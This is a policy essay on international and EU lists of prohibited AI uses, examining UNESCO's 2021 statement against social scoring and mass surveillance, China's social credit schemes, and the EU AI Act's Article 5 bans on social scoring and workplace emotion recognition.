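# What lists of prohibited AI uses achieve in international governance

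## What a prohibited-use list is and how to tell whether it works

A prohibited-use list is a legal or political text that forbids specific uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and leaves other uses allowed or regulated. One common entry is social scoring, rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse because of the rating. Another is giving a machine the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The best-known list in binding law is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Others are national laws, declarations, or United Nations resolutions that no court enforces. Diplomats and campaigners also use the wider term "red lines" for proposed absolute limits on how AI is used or how an AI system itself behaves.

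A prohibition leaves no compliant way to do something, whereas ordinary regulation lets a maker sell a product after testing and documenting it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all rest on the claim that some risks are "categorically intolerable" and call for prohibition rather than careful management.

### Use, capability and purpose

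Each entry on a prohibited-use list is a use ban, a rule against doing a particular thing with a technology, whatever the technology can do. Lawmakers can also set a capability limit, which restricts a system's capabilities, or restricts building or releasing it, regardless of its intended use. Treaty law on chemical and biological weapons contains a third kind of rule, the general-purpose criterion, which bans things based on the purpose for which somebody holds or makes them. It therefore covers new substances or techniques without naming them.

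A face-recognition model turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored ones. The same model can unlock a phone, find a missing child in a crowd, or identify everyone who came to a protest. A legislature worried about the protest could write three kinds of rule. A use ban forbids the police to run face recognition at demonstrations. The company may still sell the model, the police may still own it for other work, and nobody breaks the law until an officer uses it on the crowd. A capability limit forbids anyone to release a system that can match a face in a crowd against more than, say, a million stored faces. An inspector can test the model before it goes on sale, but the limit may also make the search for the missing child illegal. A general-purpose criterion forbids holding any system for the purpose of identifying demonstrators. This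 also covers a program that recognises people by their walk, even if no legislator had heard of one, but somebody has to prove what the police had the system for.

(The vocabulary is unlucky. A "general-purpose AI model" is something else entirely: a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Such models are what make the choice between these rules hard, since a rule on the model touches every one of its uses.)

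Lawmakers have mostly banned uses of AI rather than capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of places that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. They found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". They reason that training determines a model's capabilities and every product built on the model inherits them, but a regulator looking at one product will not see them. The claim that enforcement waits on harm is a little too strong for use bans in general. A legislature can also forbid selling a system for the banned use, as the EU did in Article 5 of its AI Act, which lets an authority step in before anyone gets hurt, provided the seller is candid about what the system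 is for. A pure capability limit applies even earlier. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop anyone from building superintelligence, whatever they wanted it for.

### How a list could change behaviour

International law has few police and few courts with power over states, so the case for lists rests largely on less direct effects.

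One possible effect of a list is stigma, the damage to the reputation of actors who engage in a practice, which can also affect those who never accepted the ban. Once a text names a practice as wrong, journalists, rival governments and customers can point to a specific act and call it a breach. The government or company concerned is then supposed to lose standing, and perhaps contracts or allies, which leads some actors to decide that the practice is no longer worth it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and holds that people recognise a breach because it provokes disapproval. The evidence of stigma therefore lies partly in excuses, since a government that explains at length why it must continue a practice has accepted that the practice needs justifying. The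 paper rightly separates this evidence from actual conduct, because a government can feel obliged to make excuses and still change nothing.

The chain can also start without a text. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 to a taboo that developed by custom. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles resented the taboo in 1953 and wanted to be rid of it, but official statements that nuclear weapons were now ordinary munitions did not change their status. Schelling thinks tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones. This supports the hope that stigma can restrain unwilling states, but it also makes it harder to credit a list with creating the stigma, which may be older than the list.

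Norm diffusion is the spread of a rule from one legal or political text into the laws of other states. Finnemore and Sikkink describe it as a "life cycle" with three stages. In the emergence stage, committed campaigners persuade a few governments, usually against resistance. If enough governments are persuaded, a cascade begins, in which early adopters press the others to join, and they do so because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, or a good opinion of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, the rule seems so obvious that hardly anyone debates it.

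Women's suffrage shows how a norm can spread slowly at first and then quickly. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Conference, twenty states had given women the vote. They were roughly a third of the states then existing, and all of them had faced strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed within twenty years, including countries with no such pressure. Those countries suggest a test of a norm's international influence, because a state that adopts a rule nobody at home was demanding has probably taken it from abroad. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted a norm, but they admit that they have no theory of why tipping happens and that many norms never get there. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A "critical" state is one whose absence would compromise the goal, and a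 state that never had the practice is not critical in that sense. Finnemore and Sikkink also report arguments that clear and specific norms spread better than complex ones, which would favour a short list of named uses.

Speeches about AI often mention signalling and coordination together, but the two are different. States signal when they use a public commitment to tell other states something about their intentions. They coordinate when they settle on the same rule because each prefers to follow it if the others do. A promise that a state can make without giving anything up can be enough for coordination but nearly useless as a signal. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why. Such a promise is highly credible if it is both self-committing and self-signalling. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to keep it once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the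 speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. For example, if two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she will go to, her promise passes both tests because she has a reason to go there once her friend believes her and no reason to lie.

Now suppose a banned use of AI gives whoever practises it an advantage. The payoffs below come from Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, adapted here for two states. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

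| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A breaks the ban** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

State A gains a point by breaking the ban, whether state B keeps it (8 instead of 7) or breaks it (6 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both break the ban and get 6, although both would prefer the 7 they would get if both kept it. Talking does not help, because each state would like the other to believe its promise whether or not it means to keep it, and neither has a reason to do so.

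Many real bans may fall between the restaurant and the dilemma. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, but if only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag will keep a promise to do the same. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants that promise to be believed, because the rabbit hunter gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing here, while Farrell and Rabin suspect it would achieve a good deal. Disagreements over non-binding AI pledges resemble this one.

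The standard way to make a doubted promise more credible is to attach a cost to it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* distinguishes sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens, from tying hands, where the sender bears a cost only if it breaks its word. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, counts votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, so joining a list need not be pure cheap talk. But the cost arises only if somebody notices the breach and cares about it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country benefited. They also point out that a large shift in power can make the gain from breaking a promise far larger than the penalty, and that the next leaders may want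 different things.

For coordination, the wording of a rule may matter more than the penalty for breaking it. Schelling (1980) described a focal point as an option so conspicuous that each side expects the other to expect it. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station. His military example is poison gas, which went unused in the Second World War largely without any explicit bargain. Allowing "some gas" would have required the sides to settle how much, where and against whom, and "no gas" avoided those questions. He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. On this reasoning, a flat ban is easier to converge on than a numerical threshold, and each exception reduces that advantage.

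Farrell and Rabin find the emphasis on silent coordination surprising, since people in small groups can usually talk and will then find something better than the railway station. Governments can talk too, but Schelling argued that conspicuous options also influence open negotiations. Farrell and Rabin allow that a rigid convention may work better than talk when interests conflict and nobody controls the conversation.

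### Three objections, stated so that facts can settle them

The first complaint about lists is that they fall behind new techniques. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that rules for what AI systems may output have this problem, because nobody can list every dangerous case and people add new red lines only after new dangers have emerged. The same could happen to a list of prohibited uses. A harmful use would confirm the complaint if it appeared after the list was drafted, plainly violated the purpose of the ban, and fell outside its wording. The time taken to amend the text would then show how serious the lag is. If the old wording already covers the new technique, the objection fails in that case.

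Critics also expect relabelling, in which a banned practice, or a close variant of it, continues under a description that the ban does not cover. Signs of this include a renamed contract with the same supplier, the same data and the same consequences for the same people. If a practice survives only after losing the feature that made it harmful, that is not relabelling, and it is arguably a success for the ban.

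Another objection is that a use ban leaves the underlying capability unrestricted. That is true of every use ban by definition, so finding a capable system still on the market doesn't show that the ban has failed. The objection matters when someone commits the banned act with a system they already lawfully had, or could start doing so within days of deciding to. The remaining capability matters much less if the banned use needs special equipment, data or staff that the ban has removed.

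### The selection problem

A list of prohibited uses could have no recorded breaches and still have changed nothing, because states tend to accept bans on what they would not have done anyway. The classic statement of this selection problem is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It was a reply to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties with hardly any enforcement, and who inferred that enforcement matters little.

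A high compliance rate may only mean that governments signed easy treaties. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore ask about a treaty's "depth", the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

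Deeper cuts also need stronger threats to sustain them in the model Downs and colleagues use, in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-round suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Downs and colleagues reject the inference that an agreement works because everyone complies with it. They do not say that shallow agreements are bad, and they accept that some deep ones have held without enforcement provisions.

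A high compliance rate can overstate what a ban has achieved. Suppose ten states accept a ban on social scoring and all ten are obeying it five years later, a compliance rate of 100 percent. If eight of them never had a scoring scheme, the ban can have ended the practice in two states at most. If one of those two had cancelled its scheme the year before the ban because the software was expensive and inaccurate, only one remains. The ban might also have kept some of the eight from starting, which would be a real effect, but their compliance is not evidence of it. Better evidence would be signs that they had been moving towards a scheme, such as a budget line, a pilot project or a call for tenders that officials withdrew once the ban was in place.

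The number of signatures or breaches shows little about whether a ban works. Judging a particular ban requires a short history of who accepted it, whether they included the states or companies whose conduct it was meant to stop, and what they were doing before. The history also needs to cover what changed afterwards, in conduct as well as in wording, and what else could explain the change, such as cost, a technology that never worked, a new government, or a domestic law that was coming anyway.

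## UNESCO's 2021 statement against social scoring and mass surveillance

In 2021, nearly every government in the world accepted a statement by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The statement is in paragraph 26 of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published 2022), which UNESCO's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021.

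Press coverage made the statement sound firmer than it is. UN News (2021) reported that the text "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance, but the verb is "should". Two sentences earlier, the same paragraph uses a stronger verb, stating that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights". The sentence naming the two uses opens with "In particular", so it could be read generously as giving examples of that stronger rule, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* presented it that way. But it directly follows a sentence about irreversible and life-and-death decisions, so its link to the stronger rule is unclear.

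The statement would not have been binding even with the word "must". In a recommendation, according to UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, the General Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites" member states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need. Governments neither sign nor ratify it. UNESCO asks them to apply this one "on a voluntary basis", with no penalties, inspectors or complaints body. UNESCO also did not define social scoring or mass surveillance, either in paragraph 26 or in the chapter on scope, which describes at length what an AI system is and who counts as an "AI actor". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the statement covers a bank's credit score, a shared blacklist of bad tenants or a city's camera network.

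### How the sentence got into the text

UNESCO's General Conference ordered the Recommendation in November 2019, and in March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts to write it. Their consultation drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that September, and its paragraph 26 still did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments then commented on the draft and met online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which they approved on 25 June, contained the sentence against both practices in its final wording.

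It is not clear who proposed the statement. The timing suggests it was added during the working sessions between the two meetings, when delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks, welcomed the reference to social scoring and mass surveillance as a change in the final text in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), and noted that it matched efforts in the EU. The European Commission had proposed its own ban on social scoring in April 2021. UNESCO may therefore have taken the idea from the EU, which would weaken any claim that UNESCO inspired the European law.

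UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), the official record of the talks, gives a good idea of what governments argued about. Russia and Iran complained that protection for whistle-blowers had no equivalent in their law. Russia disliked the term "gender diversity". Singapore worried that a duty to share code could infringe intellectual property, and Japan did not want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI. Russia also got the words "on a voluntary basis" added, although several delegations thought this was already clear. Governments could ask the rapporteur to note their concerns, and some did so repeatedly, but the report has no such note about social scoring or mass surveillance.

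Delegations may have accepted the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance with little debate because they all agreed with it, or because nobody had to spell out what it covered. Another passage shows how unspecific wording can make agreement easier. The experts' 2020 draft named sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should be disadvantaged. The list of grounds delayed agreement on two paragraphs in the first session. Governments settled on a list that omits sexual orientation and gender identity and ends with "any other grounds". That wording lets a delegate whose country protects gay people read it as including them, without requiring the same reading from a delegate whose country jails them.

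The United States, home to most leading AI companies, had no vote on the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and attended the 2021 talks as an observer, so it was not among the 193 member states that adopted the text. It rejoined in July 2023, according to Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*, and so became one of the states the Recommendation addresses, without any separate act of acceptance. In July 2025 it announced that it would withdraw again on 31 December 2026, as Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) reports. The State Department's announcement, *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (Bruce, 2025), objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", the UN's development goals and the admission of Palestine, but not to UNESCO's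 work on AI ethics. Because the Recommendation is voluntary, the exit changes little in law, but other governments will no longer be able to remind the United States that it belongs to the body that adopted it.

### China as the hard test

China, which many people associate with social scoring, joined in adopting the statement. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* called China's support significant, although the text is not binding. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* quotes the UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos, who described such technologies as invasive but did not name any country. China is a good place to look for evidence that paragraph 26 changed conduct.

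China has no single national score that an AI computes for every citizen from cameras, purchases and social media posts, though people abroad often imagine one. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, made this point in 2019 in *Untrustworthy: Social Credit Isn't What You Think It Is*. "Social credit" is closer to a policy slogan that covers many separate schemes, most of them meant to make people and companies obey existing rules. China's cabinet, the State Council, launched the national effort with a plan in 2014.

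The harshest schemes are blacklists. China's Supreme People's Court has run the best-known one since 2013. It names people and companies that can pay a court judgment but have not done so, and people on it cannot buy plane tickets, among other restrictions. By the government's count, blacklists blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket in 2018. Other agencies keep lists of businesses that evade tax or do not pay migrant workers.

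Much of the rest is company regulation. Every registered firm has an 18-digit credit code, under which agencies file its licences, inspections and fines. A firm with a bad record can face more inspections or lose public contracts.

Some local governments did score citizens. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points, lost points for traffic offences and gained them for things like charity work. High scorers received perks. Pilots like this come closest to what the UNESCO sentence seems to describe, but they relied heavily on officials who recorded what people had done. The court blacklist also barely needs AI, since a court enters a debtor's name and the airline's booking system blocks the ticket purchase. Paragraph 26 is about AI systems, so on a strict reading it does not cover a list of names in a database, however severe the punishment for being on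 it.

The Chinese government has restricted parts of its social credit system. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office told ministries and local governments that they needed a legal basis before they recorded conduct as untrustworthy or punished anyone for it. A year later, central agencies published national catalogues of the data and penalties they would allow. The city of Rongcheng reportedly made its scoring voluntary. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 further measures to create uniform national rules for government bodies, companies, social organisations and individuals. Other guidance that year dealt with how people and firms can clear their records.

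UNESCO can hardly have caused the main change, because the guidance of December 2020 came six months before governments approved the sentence. The first catalogues appeared a month after UNESCO adopted its text, but the 2020 guidance had already called for them. A domestic explanation fits better, since local officials had attached credit penalties to many kinds of petty misconduct and central officials complained of overreach. China also did not rename anything to get round the text, and its official documents still use the term "social credit". Paragraph 26 gives it no reason to stop, because it does not connect social credit with social scoring.

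The term "mass surveillance" is more awkward for China. In 2019 Human Rights Watch described a police data platform in Xinjiang that flagged people for investigation for reasons such as unusually high electricity use. China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, three weeks before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and it permits cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them. A government with such a law can oppose "mass surveillance" internationally without counting its own cameras as an example of it.

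Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Britain, which also adopted the recommendation, intercepts communications in bulk. Its parliamentary intelligence committee has denied that this is blanket surveillance, while the civil liberties group Liberty calls it mass surveillance. In May 2021, between the two UNESCO sessions, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier interception rules had violated the right to privacy, but accepted that a state may intercept in bulk if it has proper safeguards. Two governments could read that judgment carefully and still disagree about what paragraph 26 forbids.

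No government is known to have stopped, changed or renamed a programme because of the UNESCO text. This is weaker evidence that the text had no effect than it sounds, because nobody has the job of looking for such cases.

### What UNESCO's own data measure

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is a readiness assessment, which examines how well prepared a country is for AI. It covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. UNESCO (2025) counted more than 70 countries where the assessment was under way.

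The results are about capacity. In Kenya, 17 percent of rural residents had an internet connection, compared with 44 percent of city residents. In South Africa, 15 percent of the population had basic computer skills. Indonesia spent 0.2 percent of its national income on research and development, and Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating their data. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no finished national AI strategy. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) describes India's assessment, released at an AI summit in New Delhi, as a review of how prepared the country is to develop and use AI responsibly.

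A ministry that wants to write an AI law can use all this. But the count of 70 countries only measures how many governments took part in an assessment, not whether any of them scores its citizens or puts them under mass surveillance.

This is partly a result of the negotiations. Russia argued in 2021 that evaluation was not UNESCO's business and that the assessments should be available only on request. Many states disagreed, but they replied that UNESCO would work only with "interested" member states anyway. A government that wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore decline to take part. Otherwise, the Recommendation leaves monitoring to each state, according to its own "specific conditions", and suggests that states "may wish to consider" tools such as an ethics commission.

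UNESCO's constitution obliges members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. But each government reports on itself, so one that does not regard its blacklists as social scoring has nothing to report about them.

### Vagueness as the price of agreement

Global Partners Digital had made the case for a non-binding text in April 2021. With no global treaty on AI and little prospect of one, it argued, many states would look to authoritative documents for guidance. A UN agency's document would carry particular legitimacy because every state could help write it, which is not true of the EU's laws. Even states that never put it into national law would probably cite it in other negotiations.

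A campaigner in any of the 193 countries can now quote a sentence that her own government accepted, and her opponents cannot easily dismiss it as a foreign or Western rule. Later laws can also define terms that the sentence leaves undefined, as the EU's AI Act did with "social scoring." The vague wording also helps keep the sentence from falling behind new techniques, a common complaint about lists. Paragraph 26 names no technique, so it would apply to a chatbot that a landlord used in 2026 to rate tenants on their private messages as well as it would have applied to any software from 2021.

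Sceptics can argue from the same facts that the text's depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, may be zero if each government decides for itself what the key words mean. Joining was also a very weak signal of a government's intentions, since one that planned to double its surveillance cameras could join as easily as one that planned to remove them.

The statement does little better at helping states coordinate. "No mass surveillance" is as blunt as Schelling's "no gas", but China and Britain would define mass surveillance differently, and each would count its own practice as permitted. The term is so loose that they would hardly need to relabel what they do. The sentence also covers only use, so it leaves everyone free to build, buy and keep the tools.

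Counting adopters, the usual way of tracking a norm, also fails here. Little more than a year after this sentence was first drafted, 193 states had adopted it, far more than the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Adoption took no effort, so the count is very weak evidence of the states' conviction.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far on conduct. The optimists' claim is mainly about later texts, and to support it they would need a law, court ruling or treaty in which someone used paragraph 26 to win something they could not have won without it. Precise definitions of social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021 would have made the sentence far more useful for this purpose, but they would also have given delegations more to dispute. China would have had reason to resist a definition that covered its blacklists, and Britain one that covered bulk interception.

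## The EU bans on social scoring and workplace emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains the definition of social scoring that UNESCO's text lacks, and it attaches fines. Its prohibited-use list is Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now counts nine banned practices, because lawmakers added AI "nudification" in 2026. The original eight, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain at length, forbid using AI for:

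- manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same result
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality
- building face-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
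- sorting people by biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons

Seven of the Act's eight bans cover selling the system or putting it into service as well as using it, while the ban on live identification covers only use. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, which matters for social scoring because the most likely scorers include tax authorities and benefit offices.

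The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They advise regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, on the ground that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

### When enforcement began

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but lawyers disagree about when authorities could start punishing breaches. Loyens & Loeff's *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force* and the Commission's guidelines both date the penalties from 2 August 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) argues for a date one year later.

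The legal text mostly supports the later date. Under Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts it lists. The chapters on governance and penalties are listed with a date of 2 August 2025. The chapter that gives authorities their powers to investigate AI systems is not listed, so those powers began in August 2026. Although the penalties chapter applied earlier, fines under it depend on rules that member states must write themselves.

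A company that ran a banned system in March 2025 was therefore breaking the law, but no authority could fine it under the Act. From August 2025, a fine was possible at best in a country whose own legislation had already set the penalties and given an authority the power to investigate. Denmark's parliament passed such legislation on 8 May 2025, before any other member state, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Elsewhere, August 2026 is the safe date to give for when fines become possible. The Commission has also used that date, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports, but apparently for its own power to fine makers of general-purpose models, which Article 113 expressly postpones.

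In the Commission's view, the bans have had direct effect since February 2025, so a person harmed by a banned system could ask a national court to stop it without waiting for a regulator to act.

### What counts as social scoring

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Member states' governments extended the ban to private actors in their joint position of December 2022. An April 2023 draft in Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI practices* (2023) also no longer mentions public authorities. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) finds that the European Parliament made the most numerous and most restrictive amendments to Article 5, with digital rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now playing an important part. However, governments 

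extended the social scoring ban before Parliament settled its position.

The final text, Article 5(1)(c), has three conditions, and a practice must meet all of them.

The bans apply only if someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system. An agency that builds a scoring tool in-house and starts using it has put it into service.

The social scoring ban applies only to systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Both terms are broad. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics range from income and health to the type of car someone drives. The score can be a number, a rank or a label. The time requirement seems to exclude a one-off rating in a single setting, though the Commission warns against using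 it to get around the ban.

Most fraud models and credit scores meet the conditions so far, but they are banned only if the score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. That treatment must also occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The Commission's example of disproportion is a municipality that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents who return library books late, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or do too little volunteering.

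That municipality resembles Rongcheng more than any known European city. The nearest European equivalents were reward schemes. In 2022, Bologna announced an app that would give residents points for actions such as recycling and taking the bus, and Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry within months. The Commission holds that rewards can also fall under Article 5, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

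### A welfare-fraud score, changed one piece at a time

Suppose a regional housing-benefit office trains a model on its past fraud investigations. Every month the model scores each claimant's fraud risk from 0 to 100. The model uses declared income, rent and household size, but also the nationality of the claimant's spouse, whether the home has an internet connection, and what the claimant posts on social media. The office stops paying the highest-scoring 2 percent until an investigator has visited them.

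Article 5 forbids this system on both grounds. The office takes data from parts of life unrelated to housing benefit, and it cuts off people's rent money on a statistical suspicion. The Commission's guidelines contain a very similar example, which also uses data about a person's spouse and internet connection. The office now starts making changes.

| Change | Does the ban still apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
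| Drop the spouse, internet and social media data, but still stop payments | Probably | The data are now relevant, but losing rent money over a score may still be disproportionate |
| Keep all the data, but only inspect high scorers | Yes | Singling people out for inspection already counts as unfavourable treatment |
| Drop the unrelated data and only ask high scorers for a payslip | No | The data are relevant, the aim is legitimate and the consequence is mild |
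| Use the original score only to offer claimants help with their forms | Probably not | Hardly anybody gets worse treatment |
| Have an official approve each stopped payment | Yes, unless the official really decides | The score need not be the sole cause, only a sufficiently important one |
| Buy the score from a private company | Yes | The maker and the user of a score can be different organisations |
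| Score each claimant once, on application | Unclear | The data may still cover a long period |
| Replace the model with rules that staff wrote by hand, using the same data | Probably not | The Act covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that just executes human-written rules |

Asking for a payslip on the basis of relevant data lawfully narrows the practice. Claimants no longer attract suspicion for having a foreign spouse, and nobody misses a rent payment. The hand-written rules evade the ban in practice, though not in the legal sense, because the same people lose the same money. A rough way to distinguish narrowing from evasion is to ask whether the claimant would notice any difference.

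Cases in which an official approves the score are harder to classify. The official changes the practice if they open the file, phone the claimant and overrule the model a third of the time, rather than just clicking "confirm" two hundred times a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests that the Dutch data protection authority's guidance on "meaningful human intervention" could help with these cases, though the authority wrote it for data protection law.

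A real office's strongest argument would probably be that whatever predicts fraud is relevant to fraud, including an internet connection. Article 5 gives that argument little support, because its test depends on where the data came from rather than how well they predict fraud. But the guidelines also give weight to national laws that specify which data an agency may use, so a government can pass a law to permit more data, as long as it stays within EU law. The office could also drop nationality and keep the number of weeks a claimant spent abroad, which would pick out many of the same families. If an inspector asks, the office must show that its data are related to the purpose and that its treatment of people is proportionate.

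### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons: the systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students cannot easily refuse them. Parliament had wanted the ban to cover policing and border control too, but the final text left these out, so police who screen a football crowd for signs of aggression do not break it.

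The Commission limits the emotion recognition ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or way of moving. This includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the words of an email. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary from Denmark's digital agency, includes the same condition.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a haulage company can use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep. Software may also record that an employee is smiling, but if it infers that she is happy, it is recognising an emotion. The Commission also treats detecting an "angry attitude" from someone's face as emotion recognition, so relabelling an emotion as an attitude does not take a system outside the rule.

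The exception for medical and safety reasons covers uses such as therapy. The Commission reads it narrowly, so a tool that monitors staff for general stress or burnout does not qualify, even if the employer means well. Systems that do qualify must still comply with data protection and employment law.

A call centre breaks the law if it uses software that analyses an agent's voice and reports to her manager that she sounds angry. Software that reports only that she is speaking loudly is probably legal unless somebody treats loudness as a measure of anger. A fatigue warning appears lawful, but if the "fatigue" score tracks boredom or resentment and is used in her appraisal, it is still prohibited emotion recognition.

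In the most troubling version, the software transcribes the call and a language model rates the agent as irritable from the transcript, without analysing the voice. The manager gets the same kind of information as voice analysis would provide and can use it in the same way, but on the Commission's reading the ban does not apply, because text is not biometric data. Sentiment analysis of text is older than the Act, but language models have made it much better and cheaper since the Commission drafted its proposal. A court could still apply the ban to text, because Article 5(1)(f) itself never mentions biometric data. The Commission took that condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" for the sake of consistency.

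Under the ban on workplace emotion recognition, companies can still lawfully have software capable of the banned use. A call centre may use it to analyse customers' voices, and the agent's voice is on the same recording, so a manager could begin the banned use without new software. The Commission expects suppliers to forbid that use in their contracts and to act when they learn of misuse, but not to monitor their customers generally. Social scoring is harder to start because someone must first obtain data from unrelated parts of people's lives, which data protection law often restricts.

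### Which law stopped the earlier systems

European courts and regulators had stopped or restricted several scoring systems before Article 5 existed, mostly without any law about AI.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender relies heavily on the score. The Commission takes the same approach to social scoring, so a bureau is not exempt from Article 5 of the AI Act merely because it only supplies the score.

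Ordinary credit scoring is lawful under Article 5, and it would be unfair to call it social scoring, because a lender that looks at income, debts and missed payments is using financial data for a financial decision. If the lender also considered the applicant's friends or hobbies, the ban could apply. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit already forbids part of this, since lenders may not take information from social networks when they assess creditworthiness. Landlords who ask for a credit record are a harder case. Rent is a regular payment, so credit history is arguably relevant, but a person who fell behind on a phone bill six years ago may end up without a home because of it.

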